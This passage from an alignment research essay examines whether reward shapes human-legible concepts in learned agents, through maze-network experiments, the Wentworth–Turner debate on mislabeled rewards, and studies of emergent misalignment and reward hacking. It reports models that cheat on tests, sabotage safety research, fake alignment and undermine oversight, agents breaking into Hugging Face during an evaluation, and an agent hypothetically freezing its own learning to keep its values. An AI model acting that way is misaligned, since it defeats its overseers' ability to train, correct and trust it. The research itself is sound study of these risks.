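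For the cheese, this is the best evidence in these experiments that reward attached to a nameable thing inside the network. But the researchers looked for cheese because they already knew what the game was about, and the 11 channels also affected the network's moves slightly through something other than the cheese's location. For the corner, they had only behavioral evidence. They took the name from Langosco's earlier work and didn't identify a circuit for it. In some mazes the network went to neither place, and predictions based on the three distances were wrong for nearly 18% of its choices. Some of those errors may be due to chance, and some may come from influences that neither name describes.

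Turner thought the project had found shards, and he said he wouldn't have tried it without shard theory. He later said he had stopped writing about the theory because he got stuck, burned out, and felt he wasn't getting his intuitions across. Further theory also seemed less important to him because he hadn't confirmed some of his basic suspicions by experiment, so he decided to look for results instead. One of these suspicions was that real systems develop several shards for different situations, and he counted the maze network as evidence for it.

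So when he published the diamond story in October 2022, he hadn't yet tested even the claim that reward produces several context-dependent goals. The maze network now supports that claim, at least for one small system. It gives much less evidence about whether those goals form around human concepts, because the maze has few objects and people drew all of them.

### Finding the cases nobody thought of

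In the CoinRun and maze experiments, a person had to know what to vary. Later work addresses this weakness. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that training rarely finds a perfect policy. Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 in each maze, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner averages at most 0.01 below the best possible score, so training that stops once an agent is within 0.02 of that score can stop with this one. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of later mazes, and the agent scores 0.5 below the best possible in each of those, its average shortfall rises to 0.45.

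They prove that ordinary training always leaves this possibility open when the revealing cases are rarer than the training error. The theorem doesn't say how often it happens, and Langosco's result with 2% of levels suggests that rare cases can sometimes be enough. Their alternative uses regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best score it could have had in a particular maze θ:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

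Here V is the expected score, π is the agent's policy, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. A second process keeps choosing the mazes where the agent's regret is greatest. An agent that always goes to the corner would soon train almost entirely on mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the lowest achievable, the agent will be within 0.02 of the best score on any mixture of those mazes, so it can't be going to the corner when that means missing the cheese.

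Current training methods only approximate this. In grid mazes with cheese usually in the corner, ordinary randomized training produced agents that went for the corner. Regret-based methods produced such agents less often. They still failed in some cases, though the more advanced of these methods did better.

As in the earlier experiments, the researchers knew about the corner beforehand, but the method doesn't require knowing the rival goal. Applied to the small robot with a fourth, unnamed concept, it could find the glass pendant because the robot gets a penalty for approaching it, without anyone asking what the robot had confused with a diamond. That would remove one of the main difficulties that non-human abstractions pose for designers.

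This works only if the process can generate scenes with glass pendants and the reward is correct in those scenes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say the second assumption may fail in practice. If the person judging the pendant also mistakes it for a diamond, a robot that rightly avoids it will appear to be missing out on reward. The process would then generate more scenes with pendants until the robot learned to approach them.

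## Mistaken rewards and what language models learn from them

John Wentworth's main objection to Turner's story was that it assumed the people handing out rewards never make mistakes like the one with the glass pendant. In the discussion under *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, he called this a fatal flaw. Turner's first version had used the word "perfectly" in that part of the story, and he replied that he probably shouldn't have written it, since nothing in the story depended on it. Pope joined the discussion, but the three of them never settled how much a few wrong rewards matter.

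Wentworth argued that when a rater accepts a convincing fake diamond, the concept of what the rater accepts predicts the reward and the concept of a diamond does not. The reverse, in which "diamond" is the better predictor, almost never happens. Wentworth therefore expected training to strengthen a shard for the labeling process more than the shard for diamonds.

### Which mistakes are dangerous

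Pope doubted that a robot would work out the labeling process. Rewards shape people throughout their lives, but people only learn about the brain's reward circuits by reading neuroscience. He thought it was very hard for any learner to infer the hidden source of what it observes, and that learners who try usually guess wrong, as people did when they blamed natural disasters on an angry god. Neural networks also often memorize the exceptions to a simple rule instead of learning the more complex rule that explains them.

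Wentworth partly accepted this but thought the robot needed much less. People's mistakes usually follow simple patterns, and a shard that exploits such a pattern would earn more reward than the intended shard. His example was a simulated robot hand that learned, without needing a theory of human raters, to hover between the camera and a ball so that it looked to the raters as if it was grasping the ball.

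Turner asked which mistakes Wentworth had in mind, and suggested that a person might reward 99% of the robot's approaches to cut gems but only 90% of its approaches to uncut ones, or might be grumpy for the first five minutes and press the button 5% less often. As far as Turner could see, the worst result would be a robot that prefers cut gems. Wentworth answered that these are all missing rewards, which are mostly harmless, and that the dangerous mistake is rewarding something the designers don't want.

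The two kinds of mistake aren't entirely distinct. An uncut diamond is one of the few objects that activate "diamond" without activating "looks like a diamond". When the rater forgets to reward it, only "diamond", the intended concept, loses credit.

Turner didn't think it would be dangerous to reward the robot for a fake diamond either. He expected the robot to end up valuing both diamonds and things that look like them, and many later rewards to strengthen only the diamond-shard. His examples were rewards for collecting diamonds in video games and looking for them in text adventures. But a diamond in a text adventure contains no carbon and has no appearance, so these rewards might instead strengthen something like "whatever people call a diamond".

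In a footnote, Turner said he generally expected the intended value to weaken smoothly as the designers made more mistakes, except that a very weak shard might not survive. An accidental reward while the robot is near a wall might slightly strengthen a habit of turning around near walls. He was willing to accept a robot with a few such habits as long as its diamond-shard was strong.

### Ten fakes in a thousand rewards

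Much of this disagreement is about arithmetic. In an invented example, with figures that neither Wentworth nor Turner used, the robot earns 1,000 rewards for approaching stones the rater takes to be diamonds, but ten of the stones are fake. The rewards could reinforce the concept "diamond" or the concept "looks like a diamond".

Wentworth expected the weight of a shard to grow exponentially with the amount of information it predicts correctly. On the 990 real diamonds, "diamond" and "looks like a diamond" predict the reward equally well, so those rewards don't favor either. Suppose that on each fake, "looks like a diamond" gave the reward a probability of 0.99 and "diamond" gave it 0.01. If weights multiply by predictive success, each fake multiplies the lead of "looks like a diamond" by 99. That lead is 99 to 1 after one fake and 99¹⁰ to 1, or about 9 × 10¹⁹ to 1, after ten, which leaves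 "diamond" with practically no influence.

If each concept instead gains one point for every reward it was active for, the look-alike leads by 1,000 to 990. Turner guessed something close to this, with the damage proportional to the share of mistakes. He thought exponential weighting would probably break his story even if the rater never made a mistake, because one or a few shards would control nearly every decision.

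The small robot's learning rule is much closer to adding. If it has these two concepts, both at strength 1 with weights starting at zero, and the ten fakes arrive at even intervals among the 1,000 rewards, the weights end at about 3.7 for "diamond" and 4.0 for "looks like a diamond", a lead of 8%. The lead is small because the robot has approached 99 real diamonds before it meets the first fake. It is already 93% likely to approach that fake, so the reward adds only 0.07 to the weight for "looks like a diamond". By the tenth fake, the gain is 0.02. A fake at the first reward would have added 0.5.

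But this robot also approaches nearly every fake, and it would do so even if the rater had never rewarded it for approaching one. The two weights would then have tied at about 3.8, which gives a 98% chance of approaching a fake. The robot needs penalties for approaching fakes, which is why Turner's contrast cases matter.

With contrast cases, the rater penalizes the fakes they notice and rewards the ones they miss. Let q be the share they miss. If the robot can't tell the two sorts of fake apart, the average change to the look-alike's weight each time it meets one is

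α · p · (1 − p) · (2q − 1)

where p is its current chance of approaching. This is negative whenever the rater catches more than half of the fakes. A rater who misses 10% of them teaches the robot to avoid fakes at 80% of the speed of a perfect rater, which is the smooth relationship Turner expected.

The result changes if the robot has a concept for fakes that get past the rater. That concept is active only when a fake earns a reward, so its weight can only rise, and with enough training the robot will approach those fakes. Wentworth had pointed out that labeled fakes help only when the rater can tell they are fakes. The adding rule affects how long the failure takes but doesn't prevent it. Data about jewelers and thieves would help the robot learn what a real diamond is, but also what a jeweler fails to notice.

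Turner's robot would also have many layers, and a concept's influence can compound in such a network. Suppose that influence is the product of two weights in successive layers. Each weight then changes in proportion to the other, so the influence grows faster the larger it already is. This is closer to Wentworth's picture, although the growth stops once the robot fully expects the reward.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, observed this kind of stop in a language model that learned to cheat on coding tests. Their learning rule samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once nearly every answer cheated successfully, none scored above average and the model almost stopped changing. They report that in one of their two sets of runs, its other misbehavior also stayed flat from then on. The thousand rewards in the example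 would therefore have unequal effects, and the outcome would depend more on when the fakes came than on how many there were.

The commenter who suspected that very large networks promote all the relevant hypotheses at once also compared them to Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner multiplies the odds of each hypothesis by some factor with every observation, so this view leads to Wentworth's rule. It is uncertain how well the comparison describes a network trained by reward. Turner objected that the robot isn't making predictions about labels, and he thought human values clearly don't form this way.

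Wentworth later said that the exponential rule wasn't obvious and that his argument didn't depend on it. Even without that rule, a robot might come to care about the look-alike because it was trained for a long time on varied data, because its learning process was good at finding the best possible fit, or because its shards competed and the winner made every decision. Turner said he had become a little more worried but still expected the diamond-shard to be one of the main shards.

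### Many imperfect shards

Pope expected a large ensemble of shards, each based on a slightly different interpretation of what a diamond is, so he didn't think one shard had to replace the other. The robot would then prefer some diamonds to others. For example, raters think of diamonds as jewelry, so the robot might like cut and polished stones more than a giant slab of pure diamond.

Wentworth asked why having many shards would help. The one case he could imagine was if every shard could veto a plan, so that the shard with the right concept would block any plan that left it worse off. But that requires the shards to be clever enough to bargain and at least one of them to match the intended concept exactly. If they are all imperfect, some plans will probably satisfy all of them while producing no diamonds, because conditions that fool one shard tend to fool the others.

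The arithmetic supports Wentworth's argument. If five concepts each misclassify 10% of objects and their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong about one object in 100,000. If all five concepts come from the judgments of one rater, who looks at stones through the same camera, they may all be wrong about nearly one in ten. Adding a second rater who tests how quickly each stone conducts heat would make the mistakes less alike, and would probably help more than a thousand extra rewards from the first rater.

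Turner replied that two people can differ in whether they like coffee without becoming enemies. He thought this was because human values consist of thousands of small influences, so losing one does little harm. Wentworth thought the coffee example only worked because someone who likes coffee wants to drink it, not fill the universe with it. He also cited Yudkowsky's argument that removing boredom alone from human values would lead to a terrible future. Turner still preferred more shards to fewer, since having more makes it more likely that some of the right ones influence the outcome. He would rather be certain of getting a tenth of the reachable universe than have a 20% chance of getting all of it.

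The rival concepts in this exchange, "convincing fake", "cut stone" and "whatever the rater accepts", are all things that people can name, describe and test for. So if Wentworth is right, the robot's values could form around a human-legible concept and the plan would still fail. A labeling mistake could also favor a concept without a name. For example, the rater might miss fakes mainly under a certain combination of lamp, angle and background that nobody has noticed. Wentworth's argument requires the pattern to be simple for the robot, but not for us.

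### Bad advice and a bad character

Language models give better evidence on this question because researchers can reward a model for wrong answers and then see what else changes. A language model also starts with a world model learned from human text, which is the kind of starting point Turner wanted for his robot.

The central finding is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They further trained, or fine-tuned, OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow set of 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterward the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

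Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. When they asked a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned only on wrong advice about cars for ways to make money quickly, its list included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice, and training on correct advice about the same subjects caused none.

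Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which is closer to Turner's setup. They trained o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, with an automated grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned in many of these runs. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, so they suggested that the reward drew on something the model already represented. They described this kind of misalignment as "easy to specify".

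This supports half of Turner's argument, since reward seems to have strengthened a concept that the model had learned through prediction, as he expected with diamonds. But if the designers had been trying to teach only bad car advice, they would have reinforced the wrong concept. "Gives wrong answers about brakes" fits every reward, but so does "is the kind of character who gives people bad advice", and the broader concept seems to have received much of the reinforcement.

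To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. They trained it on the kind of text GPT-4o had learned from before any fine-tuning, and it produced 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models, then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see which made it misbehave.

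Of the ten features that stood out, the most influential was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its increase alone separated every misaligned model in their main comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Some reasoning models' chains of thought also referred to a role, such as a "bad boy" persona.

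They then mixed good and bad examples, always 6,000 in total, and the result bears on Wentworth's ten fakes. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, while with code it took 75%. But the toxic persona feature had already become more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

This looks more like Turner's smooth relationship than a lead of 10¹⁹, since a few bad examples among many good ones didn't dominate the model's behavior. They did change the model internally, but the researchers might have missed that if they hadn't known which feature to watch. The test also differs somewhat from Wentworth's case because it used written examples instead of rewards, and because good answers about health are evidence against a toxic character, while a real diamond isn't evidence against "looks like a diamond".

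Wang and colleagues also found that a little over a hundred examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment in a model that had learned from insecure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, but the model retrained on it remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. So the original training had apparently strengthened both a broad character and a narrow habit of writing insecure code, and the health advice removed mostly the character.

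The broad character doesn't appear equally in every answer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) partly predicted how a model would score on particular questions from its internal activity before the narrow training. They also varied the learning schedule for one of these fine-tuning tasks, hoping to get a model that learned the task equally well but generalized better, and had no strong success. If these results hold more widely, what the network represents beforehand matters a great deal and the order of training matters less, whereas Turner's account depends on both.

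### Cheating, and being told that cheating is fine

Bad advice is an artificial case because real designers don't reward it on purpose, but they do reward cheating by accident. For example, coding problems usually come with automatic tests, which a model can sometimes pass without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking, and it is the closest thing in current practice to a robot earning rewards for fakes.

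Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in 2025 in the company's own reinforcement learning environments for coding. Models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be better aligned than they were. The most reliable remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to add a sentence to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The models cheated just as before, but the broader misbehavior did not appear.

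Jose and Stastny, at Redwood Research, replicated both findings with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and ran each condition several times. They scored every run on ten measures of misbehavior, including whether the model would frame a colleague for a violation. The model became more misaligned in runs where it learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never did. When they told the model in the prompt that cheating was aligned behavior in this case, the models that cheated scored about the same as those that didn't.

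In these experiments, the reward and the rewarded behavior are the same with or without the extra sentence. Only the explanation of the behavior changes, and the broader trait appears or disappears with that explanation. One natural reading is that reward strengthens something like "break the rules to win" without the sentence, and something closer to "do what this task calls for" with it. If so, a designer who knows which answers earned a reward still doesn't know which concept the reward strengthened.

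Other studies have found similar effects in different settings. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of unwanted behavior and changed the prompts to ask for it. The models learned less of the behavior in all four settings, and the prompts that elicited it most strongly before fine-tuning reduced it most. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small models cheated on nearly every problem when the prompt included a sentence allowing it, and almost never when the researchers removed that sentence. This fits shard theory's description of a shard as an influence that depends on context.

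The evidence is mixed. A UK AI Security Institute team that also replicated the Anthropic work found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models it tested. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight but scored zero on the main test of broad misalignment, even though the toxic persona feature was more active in them. So it is uncertain whether cheating normally activates a whole bad character or only the parts that resemble cheating.

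Jose and Stastny then tried giving the model the explanation in advance. They wrote about 56,000 documents in the style of ordinary web text that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests, and trained the model on them before reinforcement learning began. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debate and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. But after the same reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, with runs scoring between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

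Another set of about 19,000 documents had the effect they had hoped for. These described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model didn't seem to have. When a model trained on them learned to cheat, its answers to ethical questions relied much more on consequences. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that this kind of training can add a new association between concepts but doesn't easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad.

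The experiment tested one model in one environment, and a company could train on far more documents. But the result creates a problem for designers who hope to check the robot's concepts before the rewards begin. They could ask the robot what a diamond is, get an excellent answer, and still not know which of its associations the rewards will strengthen.

### Correct rewards and the wrong lesson

Wentworth and Turner both treated mistaken rewards as the source of the danger. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner later produced a similar failure with no mistaken examples, in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They had a model answer coding problems under a prompt that encouraged cheating and threw away every answer that cheated. They then trained the model on the remaining honest answers, under a prompt that didn't encourage cheating, and it cheated more afterward.

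They attribute the result to the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. The model mentioned a test case in half of its reasoning texts and stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%. The final answers were honest, but the training also strengthened the habit of thinking about the tests. Turner saw this as a success for the idea that reward strengthens the computations behind an action, and said that what a model learns depends on both its answer and its reasons for giving it.

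Rewarding a robot for approaching a real diamond can teach it the wrong thing if it approached for the wrong reason. For example, if it was working out what the rater would think as it walked to the diamond, it may learn to think about the rater. Turner's 2022 story assumes the early robot is too simple for this, since it wouldn't yet know about the training process. But a system built from a language model would know about raters, tests and training from the start.

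In the discussion under *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, several readers raised doubts because the training set had only 146 examples and another language model had done most of the checking. Azarbal replied that she had also read many of the answers herself and had removed two or three cheats that the checker missed. The effect also depended on how often the model cheated before training. The training increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, although in every model it led to more cheating than ordinary training did.

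Another commenter separated two claims that Turner's explanation combines. Training on a written line of reasoning fairly clearly makes that reasoning more likely, but it is less clear that training strengthens the hidden computation that produced the answer. Turner had already conceded as much about his essay on reward in 2022. The experiment also trained the model on chosen texts and didn't use rewards, so it is weaker evidence about what happens inside a robot that doesn't write down its reasons.

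Azarbal has since described how to reverse the effect. Designers collect answers the model gives under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then reinforce them under a prompt that is more tolerant of it. Both the failure and this method depend on the fact that an answer contains traces of the circumstances that produced it.

### A trait, the grader or something else

In the bad-advice experiments, the best candidate for what reward strengthened is a trait people can name, the toxic persona. The feature for this trait existed before the narrow training, it influences behavior, and people can recognize the characters that activate it. This is probably the strongest evidence so far that reward can attach to a human-legible concept in a large network, even though nobody chose that concept.

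For cheating, the grading process is a more plausible candidate. The reasoning texts about test cases support this, and so does an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked rather than by stealing the answers. But an agent can be interested in its scorer without valuing it, just as someone who wants to pass an exam may want to know how the examiner marks it. To tell the difference, researchers would have to see whether the interest remains when the score no longer matters for the task.

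The third possibility is that reward strengthened something that neither name describes. Wang and colleagues found that each set of training examples produced a different mixture of misbehavior in the misaligned models, and that no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, even though the models had been trained on factual errors. Some of the other nine features have vaguer names, such as "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", and it isn't obvious what either has to do with wanting to harm people.

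The names also depend on how the researchers chose and labeled the features. They named each feature by reading the texts that activated it most, with help from another model, but a feature can respond to much more than its clearest examples. They also chose the ten features for their effect on malicious behavior, which people could already describe and test for with existing questions. When they ranked features using only the training examples, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so the names weren't only a product of the search for malicious behavior. But nobody has explained what most of the other features in the top 100 do.

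## Whether the concept lasts through further learning and reflection

If the rewards strengthen the right concept, the robot has a diamond-shard, but most of its training is still ahead. The assumptions about control and reflection must also hold as the robot learns more and then begins to change its own values.

### Starving the replacements

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner expected gradient starvation to give the diamond concept "job security" against the more advanced, "alien" concepts that the robot keeps learning. He thought starvation would stop the robot from acting only on alien concepts, which leaves room for those concepts to share control with the diamond concept.

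The small robot's learning rule shows roughly how strong this protection is. Suppose "diamond" is its only concept, at strength 1, and it earns 1,000 rewards for approaching diamonds. The weight rises to about 6.9, and the robot approaches diamonds 99.9% of the time. Then prediction produces a new concept that nobody can name, also at strength 1 whenever a diamond is present. Over the next 1,000 rewards, the new concept gains a weight of only 0.55, while the weight on "diamond" reaches 7.45. The two weights would have been equal if both concepts had existed from the start.

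The protection is weaker against a concept that the network can extract more easily. At strength 10, the new concept adds 4.6 to the total after the same 1,000 rewards, compared with 6.95 from "diamond", and it catches up after about 11,000. Starvation slows a replacement but doesn't stop it, and Turner's robot still has a lot of learning ahead in which a replacement could happen.

His curriculum also renews the learning signal each time the tasks get harder, because the robot fails more often and its successes become less expected. Most of the new signal probably strengthens concepts about mazes, since the robot already knows what it is looking for, but it would also strengthen a concept of where designers tend to put diamonds.

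Starvation also affects only the signal from rewards. Learning to predict changes the robot's concepts directly, even when no reward arrives. If nothing the robot had to predict depended on the difference between diamond and moissanite, a gem that conducts heat almost as well, the network might gradually merge the two. The diamond-shard would then have a different target, even though no reinforcement event had changed it.

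This gives some support to the commenter who suspected that the agent's diamond concept would keep giving way to stranger and more effective ones unless the agent itself wanted to keep it. Turner expected the agent to want that once it was smart enough, and an AI has better means of acting on such a wish than a person does. It could read and edit its own weights, try an update on an isolated copy, and reject any change it couldn't interpret. It could also quietly set its learning rate to zero.

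Small changes are the hard case because they can add up without the agent noticing. Suppose each update keeps 99% of the objects the concept covers, and the agent compares each version only with the one before. After 100 updates, the concept may share only about 37% of its original objects. Comparing every version with an early backup would catch this, but the agent would then have to decide which differences are corrections. If the backup counted some glass as diamond, a later concept that excludes glass would be an improvement by our standards but a loss of diamonds by the backup's.

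Another comment under the story pointed out that some changes don't show until the right situation arises. For example, an update could leave the AI pursuing diamonds until it saw a red object, and then it would stop. The comment also compared the agent to a person who knows that opening a certain webpage will change what they want, but sometimes opens it anyway.

### Whether early learning leaves a lasting mark

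Turner's story relies on path dependence, meaning that the order of training affects the result. Another commenter called this his main tool and doubted that it works in very large networks. The larger the network, the less each weight has to move to change its behavior. If the weights θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, the network's output f for an input x is roughly

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

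This is a linear model, and its features, the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), never change. When such a model trains to convergence with squared error on a fixed dataset, the order of the examples doesn't affect the final result. An early diamond-shard would then have no lasting advantage.

But in a network that stayed this close to its starting point, the features would be fixed, so later rewards couldn't create alien concepts either. The objection therefore removes part of the danger along with the protection from early learning. The whole history of rewards would then determine which of the existing concepts prevails. Turner's case for the diamond concept also assumed that the network's fastest directions of learning adapt to what it has learned, which can't happen if the features are fixed. So he needs a network flexible enough for early learning to matter, but a network that flexible can also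 learn concepts that replace the early ones.

The commenter was unsure how large the effect would be in practice, since designers usually give bigger networks more data, which might preserve the path dependence. They also suggested that early success could compound, with subnetworks that work well taking over parts of those that don't. This would make the successful ones easier to improve and leave the others less to build with. Even then, the successful shard has to keep the same target as it grows from walking toward visible diamonds, to planning routes to them, to planning for diamonds it has only inferred. The commenter found it too good to be true that the departures from ideal learning would be exactly what alignment needs.

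Turner answered that this is no reason for it to be false, and that some people seem to have these helpful properties. His better reply was that the robot chooses its own actions, so its early habits determine which rewards it later receives. A robot that goes toward diamonds learns from encounters with diamonds, however large its network is. This kind of path dependence doesn't rely on how far the weights move. But it does little to separate the diamond concept from a rival concept that applies whenever a diamond is present, because both are learned from the same experience.

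### What later training does to early traits

Several groups have recently tested something comparable in language models. Developers usually train these models first to predict text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and finally using rewards or preferences between pairs of answers.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion during the last two stages of training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning on real chatbot conversations raised one small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of the increase came in the first 9% of the training steps.

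The preference stage then usually changed little, but some changes were larger. On climate change, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27, more than the 0.15 by which fine-tuning on a different dataset had raised the Llama model's support for immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the early values survived because the preferred and rejected answers in standard preference data mostly take the same position, and so hardly challenge those values. They wrote a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts and trained the models to prefer one side. With PPO, a policy-gradient method and the closest of the three to Turner's, support for immigration changed by at most 0.02 whichever side they rewarded. With DPO, which learns directly from the pairs, support rose by 0.53 when the preferred side matched the model's existing leaning, and moved only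 partway toward the preferred side when it didn't.

The DPO result resembles an established shard that is easier to strengthen than to reverse. PPO's stability is more simply explained by its penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, since a smaller penalty allowed larger changes. Designers could use the same penalty to protect a diamond-shard, but they would have to relax it for the robot to learn much.

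Larger models show the same persistence. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared finished Gemini models with versions trained only to predict text and imitate examples. The team was surprised that the two performed very similarly on safety tests. They warned that the result might not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

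A bad trait can also persist. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) traces harmful behavior by Claude acting on its own with tools mainly to pretraining, the stage where it learned to predict text. Later reward training, mostly on ordinary chats, did not remove the behavior, but a small set of conversations about ethical dilemmas reduced it to zero on the company's tests. Anthropic also reports that improvements from stories about admirable AIs, and from documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, lasted through reinforcement learning.

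The 2025 position paper *From Model Training to Model Raising* proposes starting much earlier, by committing a model to values from the first word of training. It conjectures that undesirable traits would then take root less easily. The evidence on timing is less favorable. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that saw synthetic alignment data throughout their early training gave misaligned answers 13.2% of the time after all later stages, compared with 15.2% for models that saw it only in the final 1% of the text-prediction stage. Before the later stages, adding the data late had the larger effect.

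*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) reviews studies that insert such documents between text prediction and the later stages, with conflicting results. In one study the effects lasted through reinforcement learning, and in another they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason. A third found weaker effects when the model had to resist active pressure. So an early trait often survives later training, but designers can't count on it. These tests measure behavior, so they don't show whether a surviving trait still depends on the concept it started with.

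### Two possible orders of events

The order of training also matters to Wentworth's worry that the robot will learn to value whatever the rater accepts. A commenter described two ways in which events could unfold once the diamond-shard exists:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next | The agent learns how the rater makes mistakes | The agent comes to endorse its own pursuit of diamonds |
| Then | It exploits the mistakes and earns reward for doing so | It learns how the rater makes mistakes |
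| Result | A shard for the rating process overtakes the diamond-shard | It declines to exploit them, because the rewards would change what it values |

One reply accepted that an agent could learn to control which of its shards get reinforced before it learns the rater's habits, but thought this unlikely. That control seemed to be a very advanced skill that training hardly rewards, while the rater's habits are simpler and learning them is rewarded directly. Another commenter expected the agent to learn the control first, because it has to model its own motives to predict what it will see next and has much less information about the rater. It could also learn about addiction from human data, just as it learned about diamonds. Someone else added that the protective behavior is easy, since the agent mostly has to keep doing what it was already doing.

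People can refuse a tempting reward. Steven Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), giving the example that he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. An agent built from a language model would know about addiction before its first reward. But it would also know about raters and tests, so the second order depends on the agent caring about diamonds enough, early enough, to turn the reward down.

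The robot also has to recognize a fake diamond to avoid being rewarded for approaching it. A smoker can recognize a cigarette, but a robot whose concept of diamond includes cubic zirconia would walk up to one and collect the reward. Foresight therefore helps when the robot notices a mistake that the rater misses, but not when they both make the same mistake.

### When the robot's picture of the world changes

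When an agent's model of the world changes (an ontological shift), as in de Blanc's ontological crisis, it can become unclear what an older concept refers to, even if the shard, the rewards and the agent's commitment to its goal stay the same.

The history of rubies gives a small example of how learning can make it unclear what someone values. For centuries jewelers called most fine red stones rubies, until mineralogists distinguished ruby from spinel. The large red stone at the front of Britain's Imperial State Crown, the Black Prince's Ruby, turned out to be a spinel. Someone who had wanted to own rubies could now want the mineral, red stones of that quality, or the particular stones that kings had worn, a choice the old concept had not required.

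The robot could face the same choice over simulation. One commenter worried that an agent trained mainly in simulated worlds might end up valuing simulated diamonds. Before the robot understands what a simulation is, a single concept may cover both the diamond on the laboratory floor and the one at the end of a virtual maze. When it learns the difference, its shard has to attach to one of them, to both, or to something they have in common. If the shard attaches to both, a powerful agent will notice that a computer can hold an enormous number of virtual diamonds using very little energy.

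In Turner's example, the robot turns out to be software on a server farm. Losing track of "near" might do little harm there, since the shard for acquiring diamonds is the strongest. But Wentworth thought that "acquiring" was itself a tricky concept for an agent that is part of the world it acts on, and that learning it would require specific features in the environment. A person has a diamond when it is in their hand or their safe, but a program running on thousands of machines has no hand and would have to decide whether it owns whatever its robots could reach.

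One hopeful argument is that the old concept can always be recovered. A commenter on Soares's critique pointed out that a language model knows many connected facts about diamonds, including their crystal structure, price and optical properties. In any accurate picture of the world, only one set of things would fit all of those facts, so the concept could be found again, much as physicists can find Newton's mechanics inside more recent theories. This is plausible for diamond, but it shows only that an agent could work out what people meant by the word, not that its shard would attach to that meaning. A shard that formed around visits to shiny stones in a laboratory might fit its own history better if it attached to something else. If the original concept was a non-human abstraction, no human writing describes it, and nobody outside the agent could check whether it had been translated correctly.

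Another commenter listed this shift among the hardest of Turner's open questions. That judgment seems better than Turner's optimism, as long as nobody can predict how a particular network would carry a concept over.

### Soares's objections

Nate Soares began his October 2022 critique of the diamond story by arguing that a robot that only learns to approach diamonds never learns to think. Once the designers put it in environments where it has to think, he argued, the rewards will promote other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

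Turner replied that his curriculum does require thinking, with a diamond at the end of each task. He also suggested that rewards could take the robot past the people it had copied by rearranging the skills it had learned from them. His analogy was that simple formulas often predict better than experts, who are good at noticing which facts matter but poor at weighing them. He agreed that the robot would develop other goals and thought this was fine. That fits his modest goal, but he then has to explain why the diamond-shard would keep a large share of control alongside these other goals.

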